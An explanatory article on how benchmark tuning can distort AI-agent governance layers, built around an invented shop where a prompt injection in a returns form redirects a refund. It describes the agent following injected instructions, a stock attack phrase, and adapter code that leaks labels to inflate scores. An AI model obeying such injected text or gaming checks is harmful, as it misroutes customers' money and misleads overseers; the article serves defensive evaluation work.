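# Preventing benchmark scores from shaping an AI governance layer

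## How a benchmark score can become the target of a governance layer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, moving money or opening a file. Organisations that deploy agents often put a governance layer between the model and its tools. This layer consists of rules, classifiers and ordinary code that allow, change, block or escalate the model's proposed actions. It is meant to enforce a policy, usually a written one, on matters such as who may receive a payment.

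Instructions alone enforce a policy poorly. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran an agent on τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service work, with the policy in its instructions and no other safeguard. In the airline setting, 66.3% of the calls that changed a record broke the policy. A gate that checked each call against rules compiled from the same policy cut this to 2.6%.

Figures like these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Developers use them both to measure a governance layer and to improve it. They run the tasks, read the failures, edit the rules and run the tasks again. This can work. The rules in *SecureGARD* (2026) came only from training runs on one public benchmark, AgentDojo, yet no attack succeeded when the same rules were tested unchanged on two others. All three benchmarks test the same family of attack, so the result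 is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. But an edit can also raise the score without bringing the layer any closer to the policy. After enough such edits, the layer is built to score well on the benchmark, and the score no longer measures much else.

### One action, from proposal to log

In this example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and a governance layer checks every refund, email and file access. The shop's developers test the layer on a public benchmark of 200 attack cases and 200 legitimate cases. The shop, the benchmark and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

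A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent opens the returns form that the seller uploaded, which contains an instruction to send the refund to a different account. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions are in material the agent reads rather than in the user's message. The agent's model follows the instruction and proposes a tool call to refund £40 to the seller's account.

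The model can only propose a call, which goes to the core, the part of the governance layer that makes the decision. The core compares the call with the policy and with facts from trusted sources, such as the order record and the customer's own messages. Yu and colleagues built their gate on this principle. It uses facts from real tool results and user turns, never the model's own claims, so a deceived model's claim that a payee is correct cannot get the payment approved. If the core allows the call, the payment tool runs, and if it changes the call, the tool runs with the corrected payee. Either way, a log records the proposal, the verdict, the rule that produced the verdict and the outcome.

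In a test, the customer, the order and the poisoned form all come from the benchmark, in the benchmark's own format. A benchmark adapter converts each case into the messages, records and files that the live system normally receives, and after the run it converts the log and the final state of the shop's accounts into the form the scorer reads. The scorer sits outside the system and checks where the money went. AgentDojo works much like this. As *ActGov* (2026) describes it, each security case pairs a user's task with an injected attack, and the benchmark scores the user's goal and the attacker's goal separately. The results are reported as the attack success rate, which is the share of attack cases in which the harmful outcome occurs, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes.

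Where the adapter and the scorer attach can matter more than anything in the core. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put a guardrail model (a model trained to classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe) in front of other models and counted the refusals from each. When the guardrail received disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the models behind it refused another 34 to 44 unaided. When the test code gave the same guardrail the plain request behind each disguise, which no deployed guardrail would see, it blocked 98. A published results table would describe the two settings identically. Zhang and colleagues traced the inflated setting to released code that builds every stage from a single prompt field, so a developer who ports the benchmark faithfully also copies the error. They also point out that counting refusals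 at the end of the pipeline credits the guardrail with refusals the model made.

### Four edits that each raise the score

Before any tuning, 40 of the 200 attacks on the shop succeed and the agent completes 170 of the 200 legitimate cases. To rank versions, the developers add the 160 unsuccessful attacks to the 170 completed cases, for a score of 330 out of 400. A developer then reads the agent's failures and tries four edits separately.

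Eight of the successful attacks send the agent to a file called `vip_payouts_old.csv`, so the file rule blocks access to any file of that name. All eight attacks now fail, but they would succeed again if someone renamed the file. The rule has no effect in the live shop, which has no such file.

Automatic tuning readily fits a prompt to specific test tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used a prompt optimiser called GEPA to improve a terminal-using agent on 12 tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and the additions included lessons headed with the names of test tasks, with exact file paths and expected outputs. The pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. After the set grew by ten new tasks, the tuned agent's pass rate on the full set was 54.5%, below the untuned agent's 56.8%. Each task had two trials, so the original gain was two extra passes in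 24. The published rates imply that the tuned agent passed 7 of 20 trials on the new tasks, while the untuned agent passed 10. With so few trials, the text of the prompt is better evidence of what went wrong than the scores are.

The phrase rule exploits the style of the benchmark, whose creators wrote most of their attacks from one template. Of the 40 successful attacks, 30 contain the words "before you continue, the assistant must". The developer blocks any action that comes after reading those words. Attack success drops to 5%, and no legitimate case is affected. Real attackers have no reason to use the template, and Yu and colleagues conclude from earlier research that defences keyed to an attack's surface form are fragile. A guardrail model may learn to rely on surface form from its training data, without anyone writing a rule. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine guardrail models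 for one example of this by inserting stock refusal phrases into harmful responses and counting how often the verdict flips to harmless.

The developer also bans all refunds, because they account for 22 of the successful attacks. The ban fails 12 legitimate cases but still raises the total score, because half the cases in the benchmark are attacks. In the live shop, perhaps one request in ten thousand is an attack, and the ban would turn away every honest customer seeking a refund. Bans like this can also be introduced by accident. During development, one of the rules that Yu and colleagues' compiler extracted from a policy document refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had done its task correctly. They caught it by replaying the rules over recorded transcripts.

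The developer bases the payee rule on the shop's policy instead of the failures. The policy requires refunds to go back to the payment method used for the order, but the core had been checking only the amount. Adding a check on the payee stops 20 of the 22 refund attacks and wrongly blocks one customer whose old card had expired.

| Edit | Attack success rate | Utility | Cases that end well, of 400 |
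|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 85% | 330 |
| File rule | 16% | 85% | 338 |
| Refund ban | 9% | 79% | 340 |
| Payee rule | 10% | 84.5% | 349 |
| Phrase rule | 5% | 85% | 360 |

A developer who chooses by total score will ship the phrase rule. The payee rule comes second, even though it is the only one of the four that would block attacks nobody has written yet without also blocking customers. No column in the table shows this advantage, so someone has to read the rules to find it.

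In a close real counterpart, Yu and colleagues used a banking policy to compile a rule that the agent may pay only parties the user named or parties already in the transaction history. With the compiled rules in place, attack success on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 46.5% to 0%. Seven of the nine attack goals in that suite depend on whether the user named the recipient, so a rule taken from the policy can cover attacks its developer never listed.

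With the gate, utility on attack-free runs also fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks that drop is within the range of chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill itself. The rule blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment, so that, in the authors' words, "the gate secures the task by refusing it". A fall in utility therefore does not prove that a rule is lazy.

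### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the four variants

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy using measures of the money supply that had tracked national income closely. The relationship then broke down, and it did so worst for the measures they had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line that rested on limited observation, so citing it as if it were a theorem overstates its support.

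The popular wording came two decades later, in *‘Improving ratings’* by Strathern (1997), an anthropologist writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her claim that a measure goes bad as soon as it becomes a target is stronger than Goodhart's, which is that a correlation tends to fail under pressure.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a parallel conclusion about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, a classroom version of the file rule, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to particular items on the final test, which observers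 found scandalous. Campbell noted that people still debated whether the contractors should have been allowed to drill pupils on similar items from other tests. Tuning on benchmarks raises much the same question.

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal *G*, acts on a metric *M*, and accepts only states where *M* reaches some threshold *c*. For the shop, *G* is how well the layer enforces the policy on real traffic, *M* is the number of cases that end well, and *c* is the score a version needs before release. The paper names four ways optimisation can break the link between *M* and *G*.

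**Regressional.** In the simplest model, *M* = *G* + noise. Selecting for high *M* also selects for high noise, so the winner's *G* is predictably lower than its *M*. Suppose the shop's developers write twenty versions of the core that enforce the policy equally well. Their scores will still differ because language models vary from run to run, and the top-scoring version will probably score lower next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

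In the **extremal** case, *M* tracks *G* over the range where people first observed the two together, but pressure pushes *M* out of that range. When many attacks get through, tightening the shop's rules both lowers attack success and improves enforcement. A manager who then demands 0% attack success pushes the developers towards rules like the refund ban, which refuse whole classes of request. Because the policy also entitles customers to refunds, a lower attack success rate at that end of the scale goes with worse enforcement.

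In the **causal** case, the regulator changes something that affects *M* but not *G*. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades. The file rule does the same in code, though its author may sincerely believe that it fixes eight failures.

In the **adversarial** case, another party with different goals exploits the metric. Suppose the shop hires a contractor and pays by the point. The contractor sees that the phrase rule is worth 30 cases and writes it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. If the shop's own developer had written the same rule by mistake, a careful review might have been enough, but with the contractor, the shop has to change what it pays for.

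### Four kinds of misleading gain

The variants explain why a metric fails under pressure. Someone looking at a particular rise in a score has the narrower problem of finding out where it came from. Four sources can make a rise misleading, and they behave differently when the system is given new tasks.

Contamination means that test items or answers were present in what a system learned from or can look up. If the shop's guardrail model trained on web text that included the 200 public attacks, it may recognise them without being good at recognising attacks in general, even if nobody tuned it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that the model's training data inadvertently included several standard benchmarks. Holding back some of the public cases from tuning gives no protection, because the training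 data may contain those as well.

A task-specific shortcut, such as the file rule, is a rule that works only on particular test items. The standard defence is to split the benchmark into a search set, whose results developers use to change the system, and a held-out set, which they use only to measure the result. A rule that names a file from the search set does not raise the score on held-out cases that lack the file, so developers can detect the shortcut from the gap between the two scores.

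A benchmark-wide shortcut exploits a format or habit that the whole benchmark shares, so holding out part of the benchmark does not reveal it. If the shop's developers tune on 150 attacks and hold out 50, the phrase rule does about as well on the 50, since the same template produced them. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which draws this distinction, gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, the line of text after a statement of units begins a table 95.2% of the time. An agent that looks for units just above each table will therefore do well on every question of that kind, held out or not, but badly on documents with another layout. To tell shortcuts from other adaptation to a benchmark, Zhu and colleagues ask whether the task itself requires the information that a rule uses. Answering a question about money requires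 keeping track of units, and handling a refund properly requires knowing which card paid for the order, but neither task depends on where a publisher puts its captions or how a benchmark's creators like to open a sentence.

Many shortcuts are harder to spot than the phrase rule. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts shortcuts by mechanism. Direct shortcuts include string matching, lookup tables and gates for single items. Benchmark-derived heuristics include thresholds fitted to a benchmark's statistics. Suppose every legitimate refund in the shop's benchmark happens to be under £75, and the developer caps refunds at £75. The cap looks like prudent policy, and a reviewer who did not know the refund amounts in the test cases would probably approve it.

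The last source is luck in selection, which is the regressional variant. When many versions are compared, the one with the best score owes part of its lead to chance. Reviewing the code will not reveal a suspicious rule, because there isn't one. The size of the effect depends on the number of versions and the number of cases. Ding and colleagues guard against chance with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the tasks many times to see whether the difference between two versions holds up. Where it does not, they treat the gain as noise and do not try to explain it.

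The refund ban differs from all of these kinds because the fault lies in what the score counts. Its gain is real and would reappear on any new test that mixed attacks and customers in equal numbers.

### Four views on what to do

Researchers and developers respond to these problems in four main ways. Some argue that scores should stay out of the core, so that a bad result may prompt a change to the benchmark adapter but never to the decision rules. Others accept tuning on benchmarks if safeguards, such as held-out tasks and reviews of each edit, reject the shortcuts. A third group leaves the developers' methods alone and changes the tests, keeping them hidden, renewing them often and having outsiders run them. A fourth argues that no benchmark score, however honestly earned, can justify the claim that a governance layer is safe to rely on.

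## The case for keeping benchmark results out of the decision core

Under the strictest of these views, a developer may change the core only for a reason stated in the policy. The shop's policy says who may receive a refund because the people responsible for the shop's money decided it. The creators of a public benchmark knew nothing about the shop when they chose how many attacks to include and how to word them. If a developer edits the core to raise its score, some of those choices start to affect how the shop treats its customers. A benchmark should therefore be treated like any other caller. It can submit requests and record what happens, but nothing inside the core should depend on it.

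Separation also makes the score more reliable. If developers never used the benchmark to choose between versions, they can't have picked one because of a lucky run, and an attack success rate of 20% is a fair estimate of how often attacks of that kind succeed against the core. A buyer can rely on a disappointing score obtained this way more than on a better one that the developers worked towards.

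Benchmarks contain errors too, and editing the core until it passes a faulty task builds the error into the core. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, audited the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks and rejected roughly a third of them as broken rather than difficult. In one software task, the checker required identifiers and log-message formats that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution failed. Broken tasks are probably more common among the hardest ones, since no system can pass them, so the share across whole benchmarks should be lower. But a developer who tunes on a benchmark spends most of the time reading failures, and those include the broken tasks.

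### Building the boundary

The first step is to make the dependency between the benchmark adapter and the core one-way. The adapter calls the core, so its author has to know how the core accepts requests, but the core contains no import, setting or branch that refers to the adapter. A developer can test this by deleting the benchmark folder and rebuilding the system, which should then behave as before. Mozilla.ai arranges its any-guardrail library, which offers a choice of guardrail models, in roughly this way. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the code that runs the benchmarks is in a package that users never receive, and the scores are in a registry that imports nothing.

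The adapter translates formats and adds no decisions. Some benchmark cases will have no counterpart in the live system, such as those involving points from a loyalty scheme that the shop does not run. The adapter should report these cases as unsupported. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adopts this rule for testing robot systems. When a system lacks what part of the test requires, the report lists the system as not taking part, instead of silently counting a pass or a failure.

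The core also receives no benchmark name, task identifier or label. Reviewers can easily spot a field called `is_attack`, but a customer number copied from the case number is harder to notice. If every attack in the benchmark has a number like `inj_041`, the copied number reveals the label just as clearly.

The build under test must be the one customers use, with the same prompts, model versions, thresholds and time limits. It must also receive the same kind of input. A mismatch in the input inflated the guardrail's result in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

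The developers freeze the build and hash it before they score anything. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the developers record the hash first, publish it with the score and deploy a build with the same hash, an outsider can confirm that nobody adjusted the system after seeing the results. The hash has to cover everything that can alter a verdict, including settings and policy files.

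Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, extend the freeze to the people who label the cases. VeriWeave Govern is a governance layer that allows an action, denies it or sends it to a human reviewer, according to fixed rules. For a test on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, its developers first froze the experiment's configuration. They then froze the predictions of the systems they were comparing, and only after that did they see the human labels. The two annotators worked separately, from files that left out the developers' provisional labels and every system's predictions. The developers could not adjust a prompt or a rule to fit the labels, and the annotators could not drift towards the systems' verdicts. For anyone repeating the work, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend freezing at least these items:

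- the code version, container images and tool versions
- hashes of the policy set
- the threshold settings and random seeds
- a description of the hardware
- the date of the legal sources
- the raw predictions
- hashes of the annotators' completed files

### What an adapter may do

| An adapter may | An adapter may not |
|---|---|
| Convert messages, orders and files into the formats that the live system accepts | Reword or trim them so that an attack becomes easier or harder to recognise |
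| Create a fresh customer number for each case | Pass on the benchmark's name, the case number or the attack label |
| Start the frozen build with the live settings | Change a threshold, prompt or rule for some of the cases |
| Simulate outside events that the live system would receive, such as a courier's reply | Allow, block or correct an action |
| Convert the log and the final state of the accounts into the scorer's format | Turn one verdict into another |
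| Report a case as unsupported | Guess at a translation, or count the case as a pass |

Escalations complicate the fifth row. When the core sends a refund to a human reviewer, it has neither paid the refund nor refused it. A scorer that checks only where the money went will count an escalated attack as stopped and a genuine customer's escalated request as a failure. Either treatment may be reasonable, but the developers need to write down their choice before they see any scores.

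In pseudocode, a correct adapter for the shop is short:

```
run_case(case):
    shop = start(FROZEN_BUILD, LIVE_SETTINGS)
    customer = shop.new_customer(case.orders)
    shop.load(case.files)
    shop.receive(customer, case.message)
    shop.run_until_finished()
    return to_scorer_format(shop.log, shop.accounts)
```

The customer gets a number from the shop's own system, and the case number stays in the test code. The adapter never reads the attack label, which only the scorer needs. The next version contains three leaks:

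```
run_case(case):
    shop = start(FROZEN_BUILD, LIVE_SETTINGS)
    shop.settings.ban_refunds = case.is_attack               # leak A
    customer = shop.new_customer(case.orders, id=case.id)    # leak B
    shop.load(case.files)
    shop.receive(customer, case.message)
    shop.run_until_finished()
    result = to_scorer_format(shop.log, shop.accounts)
    if result.payee != case.payment_method:                  # leak C
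        result.refund = "blocked"
    return result
```

Leak A turns on the refund ban only when a case is labeled an attack. The ban still stops the same 22 attacks but no longer makes the 12 legitimate cases fail, so the score rises from 340 to 352, above the payee rule's 349. The live shop has no labels, so the ban stays off and attacks succeed as often as they would without it.

Leak B changes nothing by itself, but it becomes dangerous when someone later adds a rule, or trains a guardrail model on past logs, and the rule or model picks up the pattern in the customer numbers.

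Leak C is the mistake a conscientious developer might make, because the check is correct. It compares the payee with the payment method on the order, as the payee rule does, and on its own it would produce the same 349. But the check runs in the test code, after the payment tool has sent the money, and the live shop has no such check.

Hashing the core would not expose any of these leaks, because the code that causes them is in the adapter. The adapter needs its own hash and review. Logging the settings in force at each decision would also help, because leak A would then show up as a setting that changes from case to case.

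### Existing designs

Harbor, the system behind the audit by Shi and colleagues, has the largest collection of such adapters. It describes every task in four parts: an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. Without a common format, connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents takes up to *m* × *n* separate pieces of code. A common format reduces this to *m* + *n*, because each benchmark needs only one adapter and each agent only one connection. By May 2026 Harbor supported more than 80 benchmarks and 22 agents with about a hundred pieces of code, when writing code for every pairing could have required more than 1,700. This matters for separation because developers who write special code for every pairing have many more chances to put a benchmark's quirks into the agent. The format also separates the instruction and environment, which the agent needs, from the tests and solution, which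 would give the answer away.

Harbor's developers check each adapter with a parity experiment, in which they run the same agent and model, with the same settings, several times on both the original benchmark and the adapted one, and compare the average scores. A bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also review each adapter. Faults still got through. On all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks that reached the human audit, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the checker was waiting for, so every attempt timed out, whatever the agent did. The scores alone made it look as if the agents had failed. Parity experiments also can't catch faults in the original benchmark if the adapter reproduces them faithfully.

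EmbodiedGovBench needs more from its adapters, because it tests how a robot system responds when conditions change partway through a task. Qin and colleagues define the adapter for a system *X* as

Adapter(*X*) = (*I*, *O*, *U*)

where *I* is the set of inputs the system accepts, *O* is the set of outputs it emits, and *U* is the set of perturbation hooks, the points where the test can disturb the run. At a minimum, the adapter has to supply the task and the policy, simulate the disturbance, report when the run ends and export a record of what happened. A separate component, the judge, compares that record with the correct behaviour for the scenario. Both the judge and the correct answers stay outside the system.

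In one scenario, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug hidden by another object. The robot can open a cabinet, but the policy requires a supervisor's approval first. If it opens the cabinet without approval and finds the mug, it completes the task but fails on governance. Qin and colleagues used the common interface to run four quite different planners through 125 scenarios. Three of them completed 88% to 90% of the tasks and scored between 0.58 and 0.72 out of 1 on governance. The fourth, which had a governance filter, completed 70% and scored 0.94. These were simplified planners in a simulator, so the results show that the interface can be used to distinguish different designs, but they show little about real robots.

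Perturbation hooks are also the part of this design most likely to break the separation. If the live robot receives policy updates over a network, developers can send the test's mid-task change the same way. If they have to add a special entry point for the test, they will be scoring a different build from the one they deploy.

Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) is a draft specification for connecting one set of governance checks to ten agent products and frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI. It shows what a neutral entry point can look like, although it does not concern benchmarks. Each adapter converts a tool call into a request with five fields: the tool's name, its arguments, a call identifier, an agent identifier and metadata. The same checking code handles requests from every framework. A benchmark adapter could submit the same kind of request, and no field would reveal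 its origin unless someone put a case number in an identifier or a label in the metadata, which accepts any content. The contract also requires the system to copy the policy at the start of each session, so a test script cannot relax the rules halfway through a case. If a policy check crashes, the system must deny the request.

Under the same contract, a policy can include a list of text patterns to block. A developer could add the phrase rule to that list as one line of configuration, without changing the core's code. The benchmark would then shape the decisions even though the boundary was intact.

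### The change rule

A separated core therefore needs a rule about edits as well as a boundary in the code. Every change to the core, including its prompts, thresholds and configuration, must cite a clause of the policy and a class of failure, and it may never cite a test item. For the payee rule, the record might read:

```
Change:         refuse a refund unless it goes to the order's payment method
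Policy clause:  4.2, refunds return to the original payment method
Failure class:  refund sent to an account that is not on the order
New cases:      split payments, gift cards, expired cards, changed bank details
```

The other edits fail at the second line. No clause mentions `vip_payouts_old.csv` or the words "before you continue, the assistant must". The refund ban contradicts the clause that entitles customers to refunds. The £75 cap looked prudent enough to get past a reviewer, but no clause supports it either. A reviewer can discover this by asking for the clause, without knowing the refund amounts in the test cases.

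Software can enforce parts of the rule. An import check makes the build fail if any file in the core refers to the benchmark package. A string scan collects the benchmark's case numbers, file names and distinctive phrases, then searches for them in the core's code, prompts and settings. It would find the file rule, the phrase rule, and the lessons headed with task names that Wang and colleagues found in their tuned prompt. It would miss the £75 cap, a reworded phrase, or anything a guardrail model had learned in training. Developers can also renumber and reorder all the cases, then run the benchmark again. The verdicts should not change beyond the ordinary variation between runs.

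Reviewers can also check decisions instead of code. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose running stored cases through the old and new policies before a change goes live, then listing every case that the new policy newly allows, denies or sends for review. A reviewer reading the phrase rule's list would find 30 blocked attacks that share only one sentence.

*govbench* (2026), a small open-source package, automates this kind of check. It sends each case through the same dispatcher and permission check that a live run uses, and it stores an expected verdict for every case. For some attacks the expected verdict is "admitted", because the permission check looks only at an action's name and cannot catch the misuse of a permitted action. The package notes which layer should stop each of these attacks, such as a list of approved network destinations. If an edit changes any verdict, the overall check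 fails, even when the change looks like an improvement, so developers have to explain why an attack suddenly stopped working. The latest version of the parent software no longer includes the package, so *govbench* is better evidence of how to build such a check than of how many developers use one.

### The precedent in computer benchmarks

Processor manufacturers faced the same temptation long before AI agents existed. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes SPEC CPU, a widely used set of processor benchmarks. It supplies the test programs as source code, and each tester uses a compiler to translate them into a form the processor can run. A compiler that detects one of the test programs can apply a trick that speeds up only that program. SPEC calls this a "benchmark special", and the rules for the 2026 edition ban it.

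Several of SPEC's detailed rules closely match the separation of adapter and core. Testers may not use the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines in compiler settings, a rule already in the 2017 edition. Systems that adjust themselves while a program runs may not carry over anything that identifies the program, such as its filename, size, checksum or symbols, from one run to the next. The rules describe an extreme case in which a system recognises both the program and its inputs and simply prints the answer. The nearest thing to a benchmark adapter is a portability flag, a setting that lets a test program compile on an unusual machine. These flags may differ from program to program, but a committee has to approve them. If a flag selects an alternative version of the source code, the committee normally requires that the change be necessary for the program to work and not affect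 performance.

SPEC has enforced the ban on a large scale. SPEC (2023) noted on one result that an Intel compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up a single benchmark, through a change of "narrow applicability". Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC attached the note to more than 2,600 results, and that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. The case shows that enforcement can come after thousands of results are already public. SPEC employs no independent auditor and relies on testers' honesty, full disclosure, reproducible results and voluntary peer review.

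Under SPEC's 2026 rules, an optimisation is a benchmark special if a benchmark's name or file path triggers it, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. An optimisation is acceptable on this point if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it on to the median of ten with it off. When both sets of criteria apply, or neither does, SPEC uses a list of less definite signs, such as whether the conditions for the optimisation are too specific to occur in a real program.

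The same tests work well on the shop's edits. A file name from the benchmark triggers the file rule, and the wording of the phrase rule could only have come from the benchmark. The payee rule would pass the second test if it stopped a misdirected refund in a case written by someone who had not seen the benchmark.

But SPEC lets compiler developers study its benchmarks and improve their compilers in response, provided that other programs gain as well. Testers may also experiment to find the settings that score best. For the required "base" score, they must use the same settings for every program in a suite written in the same language, but they may publish a second "peak" score with settings chosen for each program. These rules are more permissive than one that keeps scores out of the core. A governance layer's developers could copy the two-score arrangement by always publishing the score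 of the deployed settings and separately labelling anything tuned for the benchmark.

It can also be hard to tell from the scores whether an improvement is general. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, a widely used compiler, on the 2026 suites. On three machines running at full load, the newer version raised the overall integer score by 4% to 6.5%. Much of the gain came from one encryption program, which ran 63% to 129% faster, and ServeTheHome could not say which of the compiler's many changes was responsible. A gain concentrated in one test may come from a legitimate improvement that happens to suit that test, even though it looks suspicious.

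### Letting a failure lead to a fix

If developers never correct the core in response to tests, its faults will remain. The shop's developers learned from the benchmark that the core was failing to check the payee, which they would not have learned from the policy alone. Ignoring the 22 successful thefts because the evidence came from a benchmark would leave customers exposed to the same fault.

Defenders of separation can answer that the change rule lets anything prompt an edit and restricts only what may justify it. The developers read the 22 failures and describe the shared fault without referring to any particular test: the core allowed refunds to accounts that were not on the order. They find the clause that forbids this and write a rule that enforces the whole clause. Then someone who has not studied the benchmark's attacks writes new cases, including legitimate ones, and the developers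 test the rule on them. The original 22 cases stay in use to catch the fault if it returns, but they no longer give a fair estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

New cases can also expose a gap in the policy. The payee rule wrongly blocked a customer whose old card had expired, and clause 4.2 does not say what should happen then. The people who own the policy have to decide, and they might choose to send such refunds to a member of staff. The developer should not make that decision by choosing whichever answer scores better.

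Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report results for VeriWeave Govern, in which a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. The system sends an action to human review if a rule demands it, if required evidence is missing or if no rule covers the action. On a synthetic benchmark generated from the same principles, it made the right decision in 98.9% of cases. On the 150 regulatory cases, it agreed with the human annotators on only 120. In the other 30, it sent an action for review that both annotators would have allowed. To let low-risk actions through, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend making the policy more specific and supplying better evidence. They would keep the three safety rules as they are, even though loosening the rules that lead to review would have been the quickest way to raise the score. Any revised policy will need to be tested on fresh cases, because whoever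 revises it will have seen the labels on these.

One weakness in the reply is that the change rule is only strict if the policy is specific, because a vague clause can justify almost any edit. If the shop's policy said only that the system "must prevent fraud", developers could cite that clause to justify the phrase rule. The benchmark also still influences which faults developers attend to, so a core can end up with careful rules on refunds and neglected ones on file access. Developers who make many well-justified edits but keep only those that raise the score are again selecting by score. Even with separation, a test can affect the core, because the core still reads the benchmark's text through its ordinary inputs.

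The rule is hardest to apply when the core includes a guardrail model. A developer can cite a policy clause for a line of code, but not for one of the millions of numbers in a trained classifier, and policies rarely specify the threshold at which a suspicion score should block an action. Those values have to come from data. VeriWeave Govern's developers fitted its evidence-quality score on synthetic examples separate from the evaluation cases, which is consistent with the rule's purpose. However, forgoing learned judgement can lead to worse decisions. On the same 150 cases, a general-purpose language model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the annotators on 146. Like VeriWeave Govern, it allowed no action that the annotators would have stopped, though it sent three actions for review that they would have denied outright.

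## The case for tuning on benchmarks with safeguards

A policy specifies what a governance layer should protect, but seldom how strict the layer must be with a particular model or which permitted actions become harmful in combination. Developers who tune on benchmarks argue that test runs are the practical way to learn this, and that a layer built without them will block too much in some cases and too little in others.

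*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers good evidence for this. The researchers tested CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent, three defences that experts designed for general use, with five models in three domains: a file system, finance and telecom customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted almost every attack unaided, so CaMeL had little to stop, yet it cut the model's utility from 84.5% to 63.3%. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, 81% of direct attacks succeeded without a defence and 82% with CaMeL. In telecom, CaMeL and DRIFT made almost no difference because the harmful actions used the same tools as ordinary customer service. Progent was strict enough to cut attacks sharply overall, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed from 83.1% to 56.4%. Li and colleagues adapted all three defences to the benchmark themselves, so the adaptation may explain some of the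 failures.

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skilled designer might do better with a description of the risks and no test results, using two language models as designers. On AgentDyn, a public benchmark of prompt injection, an undefended agent completed 92.5% of its tasks. The agent completed 58.2% behind a layer that GPT-5.4 designed in one attempt, and 93.7% behind a layer that the paper's system tuned for up to ten rounds. But it completed 93.4% behind a layer that Claude Opus 4.7 designed in one attempt, so feedback may matter less as designers improve. Tuning advice learned with one monitoring model also made results worse when reused with another, which supports the claim that a layer has to fit its model.

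### One round of EvoSafeHarness

EvoSafeHarness builds a separate layer for each combination of model and domain. The layer consists of written instructions for the models involved and code that determines which checks run, what input they receive and what happens to a proposed action. The agent's own model stays the same.

Before the search, the developers write a domain specification. It describes the agent's model, its tools, the sources it may trust, what the layer must protect and which parts of the application nobody may alter. It leaves the choice of defence open. The search also starts with an archive containing the undefended agent and design principles from CaMeL and DRIFT. Each round then has four steps:

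1. The Designer, a language model, reads the specification and the archive and writes a new version of the layer.
2. The Criticizer, a language model with a fresh context, looks for rules that rely on surface details of the tests. It sends the version back for repair until it finds no more of them.
3. The version goes through four stages of evaluation. Automatic checks confirm that it loads and leaves the protected parts alone. A handful of tasks then reveals whether it is broken or refuses nearly everything, and a larger sample reveals whether it is clearly worse than no defence. The survivors run on the whole search set.
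4. The Analyzer, also a language model, sorts the failures by type of attack and by the security requirement they broke. Its findings go into the archive for the Designer's next attempt.

When the budget runs out, the system picks the version with the best score on the search set, and the developers test it on held-out tasks. Nothing from that final test returns to the Designer or the Criticizer.

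DecodingTrust-Agent, the main benchmark in the paper, has 60 training tasks and 100 held-out tasks in each domain. The last three stages of evaluation cover 3, 12 and 30 tasks, and each stage extends the runs of the one before. After 12 tasks, the system discards a version only if a bootstrap shows with 95% confidence that it scores more than 10 points below the undefended agent. This protects a good version from an unlucky start. However, the final ranking uses 30 tasks, so luck can still affect which version is selected.

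### Screening rules before scoring them

The Criticizer receives the layer and the specification, but not the test tasks, the earlier results or the Designer's reasoning. For each rule, it looks for the easiest change that would let the same harmful action through, such as renaming a file, moving it, rewording an instruction or using another tool with the same effect. It rejects the rule if such a change would get around it and the specification doesn't justify relying on that literal name or phrase.

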